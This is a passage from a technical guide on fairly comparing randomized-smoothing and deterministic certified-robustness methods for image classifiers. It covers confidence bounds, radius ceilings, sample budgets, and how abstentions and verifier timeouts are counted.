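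A verifier that tests one radius at a time needs extra work to produce a radius for each image. To get radii for the networks of Wong and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues ran the released verification code inside a binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval between a radius that the code certifies and one that it does not. Starting from an interval of 0 to 1, ten steps locate each image's radius to within 0.001. This takes ten verifications per image instead of one.

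For a smoothed classifier, the file should also state n and α, because running CERTIFY with different values of either can change the certified accuracy at the same radius.

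## Choosing the confidence level and the number of noise samples

CERTIFY computes its radius from a sampled lower bound on p_A, the probability of the top label under noise. A small number of noise samples n or a small failure probability α therefore lowers the certified accuracy of a smoothed classifier without changing the classifier. As a result, a comparison that uses few samples favours deterministic certifiers.

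### From counts to a radius

The Clopper–Pearson bound exceeds the true p_A only if the observed count is so high that, given p_A, the probability of a count at least that high is at most α. The bound is therefore too high with probability at most α.

Software computes the bound without a search. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) writes it as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, where k is the count for the guessed class. If k is 0, the bound is 0. Cohen and colleagues use a library function that returns a two-sided interval with the error split equally between the two ends, so they pass it 2α and keep the lower end. Passing α instead gives a valid bound that is slightly lower than necessary.

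Suppose σ is 0.5, α is 0.001, and the base classifier gives the guessed label to 99% of the noisy copies. The table compares the results of using 1,000 copies, using 100,000 copies, and knowing that p_A is exactly 0.99.

| | 990 of 1,000 | 99,000 of 100,000 | p_A = 0.99 exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on p_A | 0.9760 | 0.9890 | 0.9900 |
| Φ⁻¹ of the bound | 1.978 | 2.290 | 2.326 |
| Certified radius | 0.989 | 1.145 | 1.163 |

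In the first column, ten of the 1,000 copies got another label. If p_A were 0.976, about 24 would get another label on average, and ten or fewer would do so once in a thousand runs. In the second column, 1,000 copies got another label. If p_A were at its bound, the average would be about 1,101, which is much closer to the observed number in relative terms.

At a test radius of 1.0, this image counts towards certified accuracy with 100,000 copies but not with 1,000, even though the network and the observed 99% are the same in both runs. Increasing n beyond 100,000 would add at most 0.018 to the radius.

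### The radius ceiling

The best result that CERTIFY can observe is that all n copies get the same label. The probability of that is p_A multiplied by itself n times, so the Clopper–Pearson bound is the value at which p_Aⁿ = α, which is α^(1/n). The largest radius that smoothing can certify is therefore

R_max = σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

This radius ceiling applies even if the base classifier gives every input the same label, in which case the smoothed classifier's true radius is infinite.

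| n | Ceiling, α = 0.001 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 | Ceiling, α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.13σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 | 2.21σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 | 2.99σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 | 3.64σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 | 4.19σ |

The three middle columns give the ceiling in pixel units for α = 0.001. Each tenfold increase in n raises the ceiling by less than the one before. Cohen and colleagues say that certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 samples, but by their formula the maximum radius with that many samples is 3.81σ, and 4σ takes about 218,000.

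Images on which the base classifier almost never changes its label receive a radius at or just below the ceiling. Certified accuracy therefore declines gradually as the radius grows to the ceiling, then drops abruptly to zero. On CIFAR-10, the model of Cohen and colleagues with σ = 0.12 certifies 60% of test images at radius 0.25 but none at 0.5, because its ceiling is 0.46. Their model with σ = 0.25 certifies 25% at radius 0.75 but none at 1.0, because its ceiling is 0.95.

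At radius 1.0, the σ = 0.25 model would have a certified accuracy of zero, and any deterministic network that certified a single image there would beat it. With a million noisy copies per image, the largest radius it could certify would rise to 1.09, and its certified accuracy at 1.0 would probably be above zero. With only 1,000 copies, the largest radius would be 0.62, and the 25% certified accuracy at radius 0.75 would also become zero. The smoothed classifier is the same in all three cases, so these zeros result from the limited number of samples.

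A test radius just below the ceiling misleads in the other direction. Someone who sees only the 25% certified accuracy at radius 0.75 would expect it to decline gradually at larger radii, as it does for a Lipschitz network. But a deterministic network with 20% at 0.75 might still certify 10% at 1.0, where this smoothed model certifies nothing with this sampling budget. The usual remedy is a model with a larger σ, which has a higher ceiling but lower accuracy at small radii.

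Even below the ceiling, using fewer noise samples makes the test stricter. To certify a radius of 3σ, the lower bound on p_A must be at least 0.99865, so if p_A were known exactly, up to 0.135% of noisy copies could receive another label. At α = 0.001, the limit is about 100 copies (0.10%) with n = 100,000 and three copies (0.03%) with n = 10,000. With n = 1,000, even a unanimous result is not enough.

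The formula can also reveal errors in published figures. A summary table in the paper by Cohen and colleagues lists 19% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 2.0 for the model with σ = 0.50, but the largest radius that model can certify is 1.91. The detailed table in the appendix lists zero for that model at radius 2.0 and 19% for the model with σ = 1.00.

In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) attributes the sharp drop to the Clopper–Pearson interval. A sample of n copies has only n + 1 possible counts, so there are only n + 1 possible intervals. All of them contain every value of p_A above α^(1/n), so for those values the bound is never too high, although α would allow it to be too high in one run out of a thousand.

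Voráček's randomized version of the interval uses this leftover error probability. It draws a random number W between 0 and 1 to interpolate between neighbouring counts. When all n copies agree, the bound is (α/W)^(1/n) instead of α^(1/n). With n = 100,000, this raises the ceiling on the certified radius from 3.81σ to 3.84σ for W = 0.5 and to 3.91σ for W = 0.1. The bound is too high with probability exactly α, so the guarantee still holds, and Voráček proves that no other valid interval is less conservative.

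The gain is small at large n. W falls below α once in a thousand draws, and if all copies also agree, the formula sets no upper limit on the radius. Anyone who uses this interval should fix W in advance, for example from a recorded random seed, because redrawing it until an image passes would invalidate the guarantee.

### What more confidence costs

*LipNeXt* rejects smoothing for security-critical uses and argues that lowering the rate of false certificates takes significantly more noisy images. The ceiling depends on α and n only through α^(1/n), so it stays the same if α is squared and n is doubled. For example, a certifier with α = 0.001 and 100,000 noisy images has the same ceiling as one with α = 0.001² = 0.000001 and 200,000. Making false certificates a thousand times rarer at the same ceiling therefore takes twice as many noisy images.

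Away from the ceiling, lowering α requires a similar increase in samples. According to Voráček, the interval width scales as the square root of log(1/α)/n when a fair number of copies get another label, and as log(1/α)/n when almost none do, so α affects the width only through its logarithm. In the first case, a normal approximation suggests that lowering α from 0.001 to 0.000001 takes about 2.4 times as many samples for the same interval width.

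If n stays fixed, the same cut in α reduces the certified radius instead. The radius falls from 1.145 to 1.135 for the image with 99,000 of 100,000 matching labels, and from 0.99 to 0.91 for the image with 990 of 1,000. A strict α therefore reduces the radius only slightly at the sample counts that smoothing papers usually use, and noticeably more at small ones.

Cohen and colleagues varied α on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to it, as expected from the logarithmic dependence on α. They also plotted certified accuracy for larger and smaller n, but these curves are projections from the recorded class counts, which assume that the proportions would stay the same at any other n.

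For larger n this assumption favours smoothing. Suppose that the true p_A is 0.999995. A run with 100,000 copies is more likely than not to be unanimous. If it is, projecting it to a million copies means assuming a million matching labels, which gives a radius of 4.35σ. A real run with a million copies would contain five other labels on average, and five would reduce the radius to 4.15σ.

The choice of α also depends on what the user wants to claim. With α = 0.001 for each image, the expected number of false certificates in a test set of 10,000 images is at most ten. That hardly affects an average over the test set, and a simple correction allows for it. But a deterministic certifier's results support the stronger claim that every certificate is true.

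Smoothing can support nearly the same claim with a union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If α is 10⁻⁷ for each of 10,000 images, the probability that any certificate is false is at most 0.001. At n = 100,000, this lowers the ceiling from 3.81σ to about 3.60σ. Keeping it at 3.81σ would take about 233,000 copies per image. For a subset of 500 images, which is common on ImageNet, an α of 2 × 10⁻⁶ gives the same 0.001 bound, and the ceiling at n = 100,000 is 3.65σ.

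The objection in *LipNeXt* is therefore wrong about how much extra computation higher confidence requires, but right on two other points. Smoothing already takes thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image at the starting confidence level, so even doubling that number adds a lot of computation. Also, no finite n brings α to zero, so smoothing cannot be used where only absolute guarantees are acceptable.

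Certifying a larger radius at the same σ takes far more noisy copies of each image. With α = 0.001, certifying 5σ takes at least 24 million copies per image, compared with 100,000 for 3.81σ.

### Bounding the runner-up separately

The standard procedure, CERTIFY, sets p_B to 1 minus the lower bound on p_A, so it can't certify any radius when p_A is below one half. For example, if p_A is 0.45, no other class has a probability above 0.10 and σ is 0.5, the full formula gives a radius of 0.29, but CERTIFY abstains. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certified robustness and security, uses the full formula, with a lower confidence bound for the top class and an upper one for the runner-up.

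Nobody knows beforehand which class is the runner-up. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon et al., 2025) describes the cautious solution, a Bonferroni correction. It divides α by the number of classes and computes an interval for each class, so that all the intervals hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, an overall α of 0.001 gives each interval an α of 0.000001.

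Two examples with n = 10,000 show when separate bounds with the Bonferroni correction give a larger radius. In the first, σ is 0.5, the top class gets 6,000 copies, the runner-up gets 1,000, and the remaining 3,000 are spread thinly over other classes. The standard procedure certifies a radius of 0.11, and the separate bounds certify 0.35. In the second, all copies agree. The standard procedure certifies 3.20σ and the separate bounds only 2.99σ, because bounding the runner-up separately gives no improvement here and the correction requires a stricter α.

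Delattre and colleagues designed class partitioning to do well in both cases. It uses the first n₀ copies to sort the classes into buckets, starting with one each for the top class, the runner-up, and all the rest. While the last bucket has a higher count than the runner-up, the method keeps moving that bucket's most frequent class into a bucket of its own. It then draws n fresh copies and divides α by the number of buckets, which was typically between three and five. With three buckets, the unanimous image gets a certified radius of 3.16σ.

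They compared the three approaches on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with networks trained on noisy images. The Bonferroni version did better than the standard procedure with large noise, where the labels are more spread out, and worse with small noise. Class partitioning stayed close to the better of the two, and gained slightly more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. It keeps the stated α because the first sample fixes the buckets before the second sample provides the counts, and it needs no extra runs of the network.

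Delattre and colleagues also claim that the simpler split of α/2 for the top class and α/2 for the runner-up breaks the guarantee. They describe a counterexample in their appendix and attribute the error to earlier work, including Voráček's paper. The claim looks too strong for procedures that, like CERTIFY, guess the top class from a separate first sample.

Among the other classes, the one with the highest true probability, p_B, does not depend on the sample. The largest upper bound over these classes is at least as high as the bound for that class, so it falls below p_B with probability at most α/2. The lower bound on p_A exceeds p_A with probability at most α/2, so the probability that either bound fails is at most α. The larger correction is the safe choice when the same noisy copies are used both to select the top class and to compute the counts.

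The disagreement makes little difference to the radius. In the first example, the α/2 division gives 0.36 and the full correction gives 0.35. The disagreement also doesn't affect Voráček's main results, which use the convention p_B = 1 − p_A. Tables should still include the rule each certifier used, because switching from the standard procedure to any of the others can triple the radius on images with spread-out labels.

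### Letting the number of copies vary

Using the same n for every image wastes most of the computation. Voráček gives the example of an image for which ten noisy copies are enough to show that certification will fail, so the other 99,990 are wasted. In the opposite case, 100,000 copies leave an image just short of the target radius, and more copies might be enough to certify it. But the first test has already used up the permitted error α, so the standard procedure cannot simply draw more copies and test again.

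Computing a Clopper–Pearson bound repeatedly as noisy copies accumulate, and stopping as soon as the image passes, increases the chance of error because each computation is another chance for the bound to be too high. If the bound is computed with a 0.1% error level after 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 131,072 copies, there are 17 computations, and the union bound guarantees only that the overall error probability is at most 1.7%.

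A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives a bound after every sample, and with probability at least 1 − α all of these bounds hold at once, so the user can stop at any time. One of Voráček's constructions computes a new bound only when the number of samples is a power of two. At 2^k samples, it allows an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities add up to α over all k, so the guarantee holds.

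Allowing early stopping reduces the certified radius. At 131,072 copies, k is 17 and the bound uses an error of α/306, so an image whose copies all receive the same label gets a radius of 3.73σ, compared with 3.88σ for a fixed sample of the same size. But images whose radius is far from the target need far fewer copies. Voráček proves that, up to a constant factor, no method can decide whether an image reaches a given radius with fewer samples at the same error rates.

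With early stopping, the procedure decides whether an image is robust at one chosen radius, as a verifier does, and stops once the samples are sufficient to decide. The bound at that point is valid, but it may be far below the bound a full sample would have given. Using such a run to estimate certified accuracy at larger radii would therefore understate the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy there.

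Other methods choose n separately for each image. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a type that makes a pilot estimate for the image, uses it to choose n, and then certifies from the counts. This keeps the stated α if the final copies are fresh, because n is then fixed before they are drawn. The ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound loses its guarantee if the pilot copies also enter the final count, if the user increases n after a failure, or if the method stops adaptively and then computes the bound from the same copies.

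RRISE does no sampling for new images. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the smoothed classifier's class probabilities in a single run. They then measure, on a separate calibration set, how far the predictions exceed Clopper–Pearson bounds, and subtract a margin from every later prediction. On their benchmarks, certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of what smoothing with a fixed budget achieved, and one run of the second network replaced up to 10,000 runs of the base classifier.

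In CERTIFY, α limits the probability of a false certificate for each individual image. The guarantee that Park and colleagues prove for RRISE limits only the average probability of error over images drawn at random from the same distribution as the calibration set. The errors may all fall on one type of image, for which the probability of a false certificate may be far above α.

A strict α also requires a large calibration set when a method uses a second network. The method's total error is the sum of the sampling error in the Clopper–Pearson bounds and the prediction error of the second network. If each part is 0.0005, the method needs at least 1,999 calibration images to set a margin. Listing this method next to CERTIFY under "α = 0.001" in a table would make two different guarantees look the same.

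### Budgets in published work and a rule for setting them

The number of noise samples varies between papers. In 2024, Voráček still described the 2019 settings of Cohen and colleagues, 100,000 noisy copies with α = 0.001, as standard practice. In 2025, Delattre and colleagues used n = 10,000, n₀ = 100 and α = 0.001 on 500 ImageNet images. With σ = 0.5, the largest radius that can be certified is 1.91 with 100,000 copies and 1.60 with 10,000. At that σ, 10,000 copies would give any network a certified accuracy of zero at a radius of 1.75, and an image could be certified at 1.5 only if at most three of its copies received another label.

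The ceiling formula gives a way to choose n before any run. To certify radius r with noise σ, a unanimous image needs at least

n_min = ln(1/α) / (−ln Φ(r/σ))

copies. For r/σ = 2 and α = 0.001, this is about 300, and for r/σ = 3 it is about 5,100. A budget equal to n_min rejects every image on which a single copy gets another label. With ten times n_min, an image can have nearly two thirds of the deviating labels that exact knowledge of p_A would allow. A reasonable rule is therefore to take the largest value of r/σ in the comparison and set n to at least ten times n_min. This gives about 3,000 copies for 2σ and about 51,000 for 3σ. If a stated radius lies above 3σ, a model with more noise is usually a better choice than a larger n.

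The first sample size, n₀, matters much less. A wrong guess nearly always makes CERTIFY abstain, so a small n₀ can lower certified accuracy but does not weaken the guarantee. With p_A = 0.6 and a single rival class at 0.4, a guess from 100 copies is wrong about 2% of the time, and such an image has a radius of only 0.25σ even when the guess is right. The error is negligible at larger radii, so n₀ = 100 is enough.

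An α of 0.001 per image is adequate when the result is an average over a test set. An experimenter who claims that all certificates in the table are true should instead set α to 0.001 divided by the number of images. The experimenter should choose α before seeing the counts.

A report should state n₀, n and α, the type of interval, the treatment of the runner-up, and the ceiling for every σ in the table. It should also mark cells above a model's ceiling, so that readers don't mistake their zeros for measurements of the classifier. The per-image results file should include the count of the guessed class as well as the radius. From that count and n, a reader can compute the radius for a stricter α, such as the one the union bound requires, without running the network again.

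## Counting abstentions, timeouts and undecided inputs

Both kinds of certifier leave some test images without an answer. CERTIFY abstains when its lower bound on p_A is not above one half. A verifier may run out of time, and some Lipschitz-bounded networks have an extra output for inputs they cannot certify. Certified accuracy is a share of all test inputs, so these images stay in the denominator and count as not certified. An experimenter may test only a subset, as Cohen and colleagues did with 500 ImageNet images, but must choose it before seeing any results.

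### What a smaller denominator does

Suppose someone tests a smoothed classifier and a Lipschitz-bounded network on the same 1,000 images at radius 0.5. CERTIFY abstains on 120 images and returns the correct class for 700 of the other 880, with a certified radius of at least 0.5 for 500 of those 700. The Lipschitz network labels 760 images correctly and certifies 530 of them at that radius.

| Denominator | Smoothed classifier | Lipschitz network |
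|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 images | 500 / 1,000 = 50.0% | 530 / 1,000 = 53.0% |
| Images with an answer | 500 / 880 = 56.8% | 530 / 1,000 = 53.0% |
| Correctly labelled images | 500 / 700 = 71.4% | 530 / 760 = 69.7% |

The Lipschitz network certifies 30 more images but scores lower in the bottom two rows. Excluding abstentions favours the system that abstains more, and dividing by the number of correctly labelled images favours the system that labels fewer correctly.

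Dropping abstentions can also give a worse certifier a higher score. If the experimenter used fewer noisy copies, CERTIFY might abstain on 220 images and certify 480. Certified accuracy over all images would fall to 48.0%, but over answered images it would rise to 480/780, or 61.5%. A procedure that answered only a single easy image would score 100%.

Some published papers mix denominators. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, applies smoothing to language models that sort network traffic records into attack categories. Li's formula for certified accuracy divides by all test inputs, so abstentions lower the result. A later table lists this figure next to "empirical robustness", the share of correctly classified inputs on which a set of known attacks failed. In one row, empirical robustness is 91.4% and certified accuracy is 67.5%.

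Li acknowledges that the denominators differ and that the ordering is therefore "partially structural". The smoothed model with that certified accuracy labels about 79% of unperturbed inputs correctly. If that share also held in the attack test, 91.4% of the correct inputs would be about 72% of all inputs, and the gap would shrink from 24 points to about five. The two columns also use different norms, so even the corrected gap does not measure how conservative the certificate is.

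An experimenter cannot guess how much the unanswered inputs would have added to certified accuracy. Li certified the same models with 200 and then 1,000 noisy copies per input. At α = 0.001, CERTIFY needs at least 123 matching labels out of 200, or 550 out of 1,000, to return a class. For one model, the larger sample cut abstentions from 23.1% to 17.5% but raised certified accuracy only from 67.5% to 68.1%. For another, abstentions fell from 9.2% to 4.2% and certified accuracy rose from 81.7% to 85.8%.

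### PREDICT and its abstentions

CERTIFY is too slow to run for every prediction, so Cohen and colleagues also give a faster procedure, PREDICT, which returns a class without a radius. It runs the base classifier on n noisy copies of the input and counts the labels. Let n_A be the count of the most frequent class and n_B the count of the second most frequent. PREDICT computes the probability that n_A + n_B tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven. If that probability is at most α, it returns the most frequent class. Otherwise it abstains.

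The test is two-sided because PREDICT picks the leading class only after seeing the counts, and either of two equally probable classes could have led. Cohen and colleagues prove that PREDICT returns a class other than the smoothed classifier's true output with probability at most α.

With n = 100 and α = 0.001, PREDICT answers on a 67 to 33 split but abstains on 66 to 34. It can also answer where CERTIFY abstains. If the top class gets 30 copies, the runner-up gets 8, and the other 62 are spread thinly over many classes, the coin test gives a probability of about 0.0005, which is below α, so PREDICT returns the top class. CERTIFY would abstain on the same proportions at any n, because the top class has less than half of the copies.

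Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. The last column of the table adds the share of answers that were correct, calculated from the rounded percentages.

| n | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% | 73.9% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% | 70.8% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 69.7% |

One sentence in the paper's appendix gives an abstention rate of 4% for n = 10,000, but the results table and the main text both give 1%.

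Going from 100 to 10,000 copies reduces abstentions by 11 percentage points. Four of these become correct answers and seven become errors, so most of the images on which PREDICT abstained were ones that the smoothed classifier gets wrong. This is why Cohen and colleagues consider 100 copies enough in practice. A prediction takes 0.15 seconds with 100 copies and 15 seconds with 10,000.

For the same reason, accuracy among answered images falls as n grows, so dropping abstentions would make the smallest n look the most accurate. A deterministic network with 70% clean accuracy beats the smoothed classifier in every row when abstentions count as not correct, but loses at n = 100 and n = 1,000 when they are dropped.

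### Abstentions that an attacker can force

These rates describe unaltered test images. An attacker may be able to raise them sharply without leaving the certified radius.

The earlier image has p_A = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and an exact radius of 0.64. With the worst-case base classifier, a perturbation of length 0.628 lowers the top label's probability to 0.51 and leaves 0.49 for a single rival. The smoothed classifier still outputs the same class, as the certificate guarantees, but PREDICT has to detect a difference of two percentage points by sampling. It abstains more than 99% of the time with 100 or 1,000 copies, and about 90% of the time with 10,000. It needs around 100,000 copies to answer nearly every time.

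The certificate still holds under the attack, because PREDICT returns a wrong class with probability at most α, but the user no longer gets the correct class.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a remedy without working it out. One could certify the smaller radius within which the top label's probability exceeds every other by a fixed margin. The cost follows from the theorem's lower bound on the top label's probability after a perturbation of length t, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − t/σ). If PREDICT needs this probability to be at least q, the new radius is

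R_q = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

The margin therefore reduces every image's radius by the same amount, σ·Φ⁻¹(q). The table gives the approximate q at which PREDICT returns a class 99.9% of the time with α = 0.001.

| Copies used by PREDICT | q | Loss of radius | Loss at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.84σ | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.25σ | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.53 | 0.08σ | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 0.51 | 0.03σ | 0.006 |

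The 2019 CIFAR-10 model with σ = 0.25 certifies 42% of test images at radius 0.5. If its user runs PREDICT with 100 noisy copies of the input and needs an answer every time, the 42% figure holds only at a radius of about 0.29. With 10,000 copies, it holds at 0.48. The reduction in radius depends on the number of copies used for prediction, which can be a thousandth of the number used for certification.

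Whether a forced abstention counts as a failure depends on whether certified accuracy means that an attacker cannot cause a wrong label or that an attacker cannot prevent the correct one. Smoothing with PREDICT supports the first claim at the full radius, but the second only at the reduced radius. A Lipschitz-bounded network that always outputs its top class supports both at the same radius. Ignoring forced abstentions therefore favours smoothing whenever a missing answer does harm, for example in a system with no human to fall back on.

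Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, smooth a base classifier that can answer "uncertain" when a score, such as the entropy of its class probabilities, exceeds a threshold. They derive one radius within which the label stays the same with low uncertainty, and another within which the output is either the same label or "uncertain". On CIFAR-10, the second radius is up to 20.93% larger than the radius of a model that cannot answer "uncertain".

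Under Cohen and colleagues' formula, a reject option can lengthen a radius. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the base classifier gives label A to 80% of noisy copies and label B to 20%, which gives a radius of 0.42. With a reject option, the classifier might give A to 75%, B to 8% and "uncertain" to 17%. The distance at which B could overtake A grows to 0.52, because B has lost more than half its share. The distance at which "uncertain" could overtake A is 0.41, slightly below the original radius.

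Only the radius that guarantees a confident, unchanged label belongs in a column with ordinary deterministic certificates. Using the larger radius would credit smoothing for inputs on which an attacker can make the classifier abstain.

A comparison can use either claim if it uses the same one for both systems. For ordinary certified accuracy, the usual practice of not counting forced abstentions is acceptable if the experimenter notes in the table that the figure describes the smoothed classifier and not PREDICT. For a deployed system that must always answer, the experimenter should subtract the margin and state the n that PREDICT uses.

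### Verifiers that run out of time

Brau and colleagues explain why verifiers need a time limit. Exact verification of standard ReLU networks is NP-complete, and the running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with network size. If the verifier reaches its time limit or runs out of memory on an image, the image counts as "unknown".

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) measured how often this happens in *CTBENCH*. They trained networks with several methods and verified them with MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. They also attacked each network and reported the share of images it still classified correctly. A network's robust accuracy lies between the certified share and this share, and the difference between the two is the share of undecided images. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

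| Training method | Clean | Certified | Survived attack | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (interval bounds) | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% | 0.11 points |
| SABR (interval bounds on a small box near an attacked image) | 77.86% | 63.61% | 65.56% | 1.95 points |
| MTL-IBP (mix of interval bounds and attacked images) | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% | 3.28 points |
| PGD (attacked images only) | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% | about 72 points |

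Dropping the undecided images would raise the MTL-IBP figure to 66.6% and leave the IBP figure almost unchanged at 56.1%. Dividing by the number of correctly labelled images would put IBP ahead, at 83.0% to 81.7% for MTL-IBP, although MTL-IBP certifies over eight percentage points more of the test set.

The PGD network survives the most attacks but has almost no certificates. Its entry of about 0% is based on ten images, because Mao and colleagues stopped after the verifier finished none of the first ten within the time limit. Running all 10,000 test images to the limit would have taken up to 116 days on one machine. A verifier that could certify 26% of images would still fail on ten in a row about one time in twenty, so the evidence for an exact zero is weak, and the entry is best read as "not certifiable within this time limit".

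A longer time limit can turn an "unknown" into a proof or a counterexample, but it cannot undo a proof, so certified accuracy on a given machine never falls as the limit rises. A short limit understates a deterministic certifier's certified accuracy, just as a small sample size n understates that of smoothing. A certifier can do more work within the same limit on faster hardware, so a report should give both the limit and the hardware.

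Mao and colleagues warn that papers often quote earlier results instead of rerunning them, even though the verifiers and their budgets differ. Their IBP network certifies 55.99%, compared with 52.85% in the earlier paper. They also changed the training, so the three-point difference does not measure the effect of the verifier alone.

A verifier divides the test set into proved, refuted and undecided images, and a good table reports all three. CERTIFY gives no equivalent breakdown because it never refutes stability.

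### The reject class of GloRo networks

Lipschitz-bounded networks return a radius for every image, so they have no timeouts. They can still be built to abstain. The GloRo networks in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) have an extra output, ⊥, alongside the class outputs, which marks an input as not certifiable at a chosen radius ε.

The network computes the score of ⊥ from the others. Let j be the class with the highest score y_j, and let K_i be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the score for class i. Then

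y_⊥ = the largest value of y_i + (K_i + K_j)·ε over all classes i other than j.

This is the strongest rival's score plus the most that its score could rise and the top score could fall under a perturbation of length ε. If y_⊥ is higher than y_j, the network outputs ⊥. Leino and colleagues prove that whenever it outputs an ordinary class, that class is the underlying network's prediction and no perturbation of length up to ε can change it.

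Image 3 in the first section's table has scores of 3.1 and 1.9. With K = 1 for every class and ε = 0.5, y_⊥ is 1.9 + 1.0 = 2.9, so the network returns the class. With ε = 0.7, y_⊥ is 3.3, so the network rejects the image. Leino and colleagues also give a tighter version that bounds the difference between two scores directly. If that difference has a Lipschitz constant of √2, y_⊥ at ε = 0.7 is 2.89, so the network returns the class.

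Training treats ⊥ as an extra class that is never the right label. If evaluation code does the same on clean images, it counts every rejection as a misclassification, and clean accuracy then equals certified accuracy at ε. In the ten-image example, the tighter version with ε = 0.5 rejects images 6, 7, 8 and 10. The underlying network labels 6, 7 and 8 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 80%. Counting rejections as errors would wrongly lower the deterministic side's clean accuracy to 50%, while its certified accuracy would stay at 50%.

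The 80% applies to the underlying network, which is the system the certificate covers. Someone who deploys the network with its reject option on will get a correct label for only 50% of clean images and should report that figure separately.

Leino and colleagues point out that adding a routine that returns only certified predictions makes any model reject in this way. An attacker can force such a deterministic system to abstain too. If an image has a radius of 0.85 and the attacker moves it by 0.4, its radius may fall to 0.45, and a network with ε = 0.5 may reject it. For the system to keep answering after any perturbation of length r, the clean image needs a radius of at least r + ε. In the ten-image example with r = ε = 0.5, only images 1 and 2 meet this condition, so the share falls from 50% to 20%. A comparison that subtracts a margin from the smoothed classifier's radii should apply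 this stricter condition to a deterministic system that rejects inputs.

### How to count each non-answer

| Non-answer | In clean accuracy | In certified accuracy at radius r | Also report |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERTIFY abstains | Not correct, if CERTIFY supplies the labels | Not certified | Abstention rate, n, α |
| PREDICT abstains on a clean image | Not correct | No effect, because CERTIFY supplies this figure | Abstention rate, n, α |
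| An attacker can force PREDICT to abstain | No effect | Certified if the claim is "no wrong label"; if it is "always the right label", use the radius reduced by the margin | n used by PREDICT |
| The base classifier answers "uncertain" and this wins the vote | Not correct | Not certified | Uncertainty threshold, and which radius the table uses |
| Verifier returns "unknown", times out or runs out of memory | Use the network's own label | Not certified | Undecided share, time limit, hardware |
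| GloRo network outputs ⊥ | Use the highest-scoring ordinary class | Not certified at ε | ε, and whether the deployed system rejects |
| Image left out of a subset chosen in advance | Outside the denominator | Outside the denominator | Subset size and how it was chosen |

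## Reporting clean accuracy and the full curve of one model

Certified robustness usually comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images, so a certified accuracy is hard to judge without the clean accuracy of the same system. A deterministic network has one clean accuracy, but a smoothed system has three, one each for its base classifier and its two sampling procedures, PREDICT and CERTIFY.

### Three clean accuracies for one smoothed system

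The clean accuracy of the base classifier f is the share of test images it classifies correctly when run once on each without noise. For PREDICT, it is the share of images for which the procedure returns the correct class, so abstentions do not count as correct. For CERTIFY, it is the certified accuracy at radius 0, the share of images for which the procedure returns the correct class with any radius. Only PREDICT and CERTIFY estimate the output of the smoothed classifier g, which the certificate covers.

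The base classifier f and g can give different labels to the same input. Cohen and colleagues give an example where each input is a single number and σ = 1. Suppose f returns class B for inputs between −0.6 and 0.6 and class A for all others. At input 0, f returns B. But only 45% of the noisy copies of 0 fall between −0.6 and 0.6, and the share is lower for every other input, so g returns A everywhere. They also prove that f and g always agree when f is a two-class linear classifier, but neural networks aren't linear.

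*Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) tested smoothed and ordinary networks on the same 500 ImageNet images. An EfficientNet-B7 run without noise labelled 83.4% correctly, while a smaller ResNet50 smoothed with σ = 0.5 labelled 57.2% correctly. The networks differ, so smoothing does not account for the whole 26-point gap. Still, a table that put an unsmoothed network's accuracy beside a smoothing certificate could overstate the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy by many points. The comparison would be unfair to a deterministic method, which would be listed with the accuracy of the network it certifies.

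PREDICT and CERTIFY also give different accuracies, though the difference is much smaller. For the same ResNet50, PREDICT gives the 57.2% and CERTIFY gives 55.4% at radius 0. For another ResNet50, with σ = 0.25, PREDICT gives 68.8% and CERTIFY gives 66.8%. Horváth and colleagues used 100,000 copies for both procedures, so the number of copies does not explain the gap. It more likely comes from images on which no class gets more than half of the copies, where only PREDICT can return a class.

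With few copies, PREDICT can give a lower clean accuracy than CERTIFY. The ImageNet model of Cohen and colleagues with σ = 0.25 has a clean accuracy of 67% from CERTIFY, 65% from PREDICT with 100 copies and 69% from PREDICT with 10,000. A deterministic network with 68% would rank above this model in a table that used either of the first two figures, but below it in a table that used the third.

A curve of certified accuracy should start with the clean accuracy from CERTIFY, because the same procedure produces every other point. This figure slightly understates the accuracy of g, which puts smoothing at a small disadvantage. For a deployed system, the right figure is the clean accuracy from PREDICT, run with the number of noisy copies that the system will use.

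### Curves made from several models

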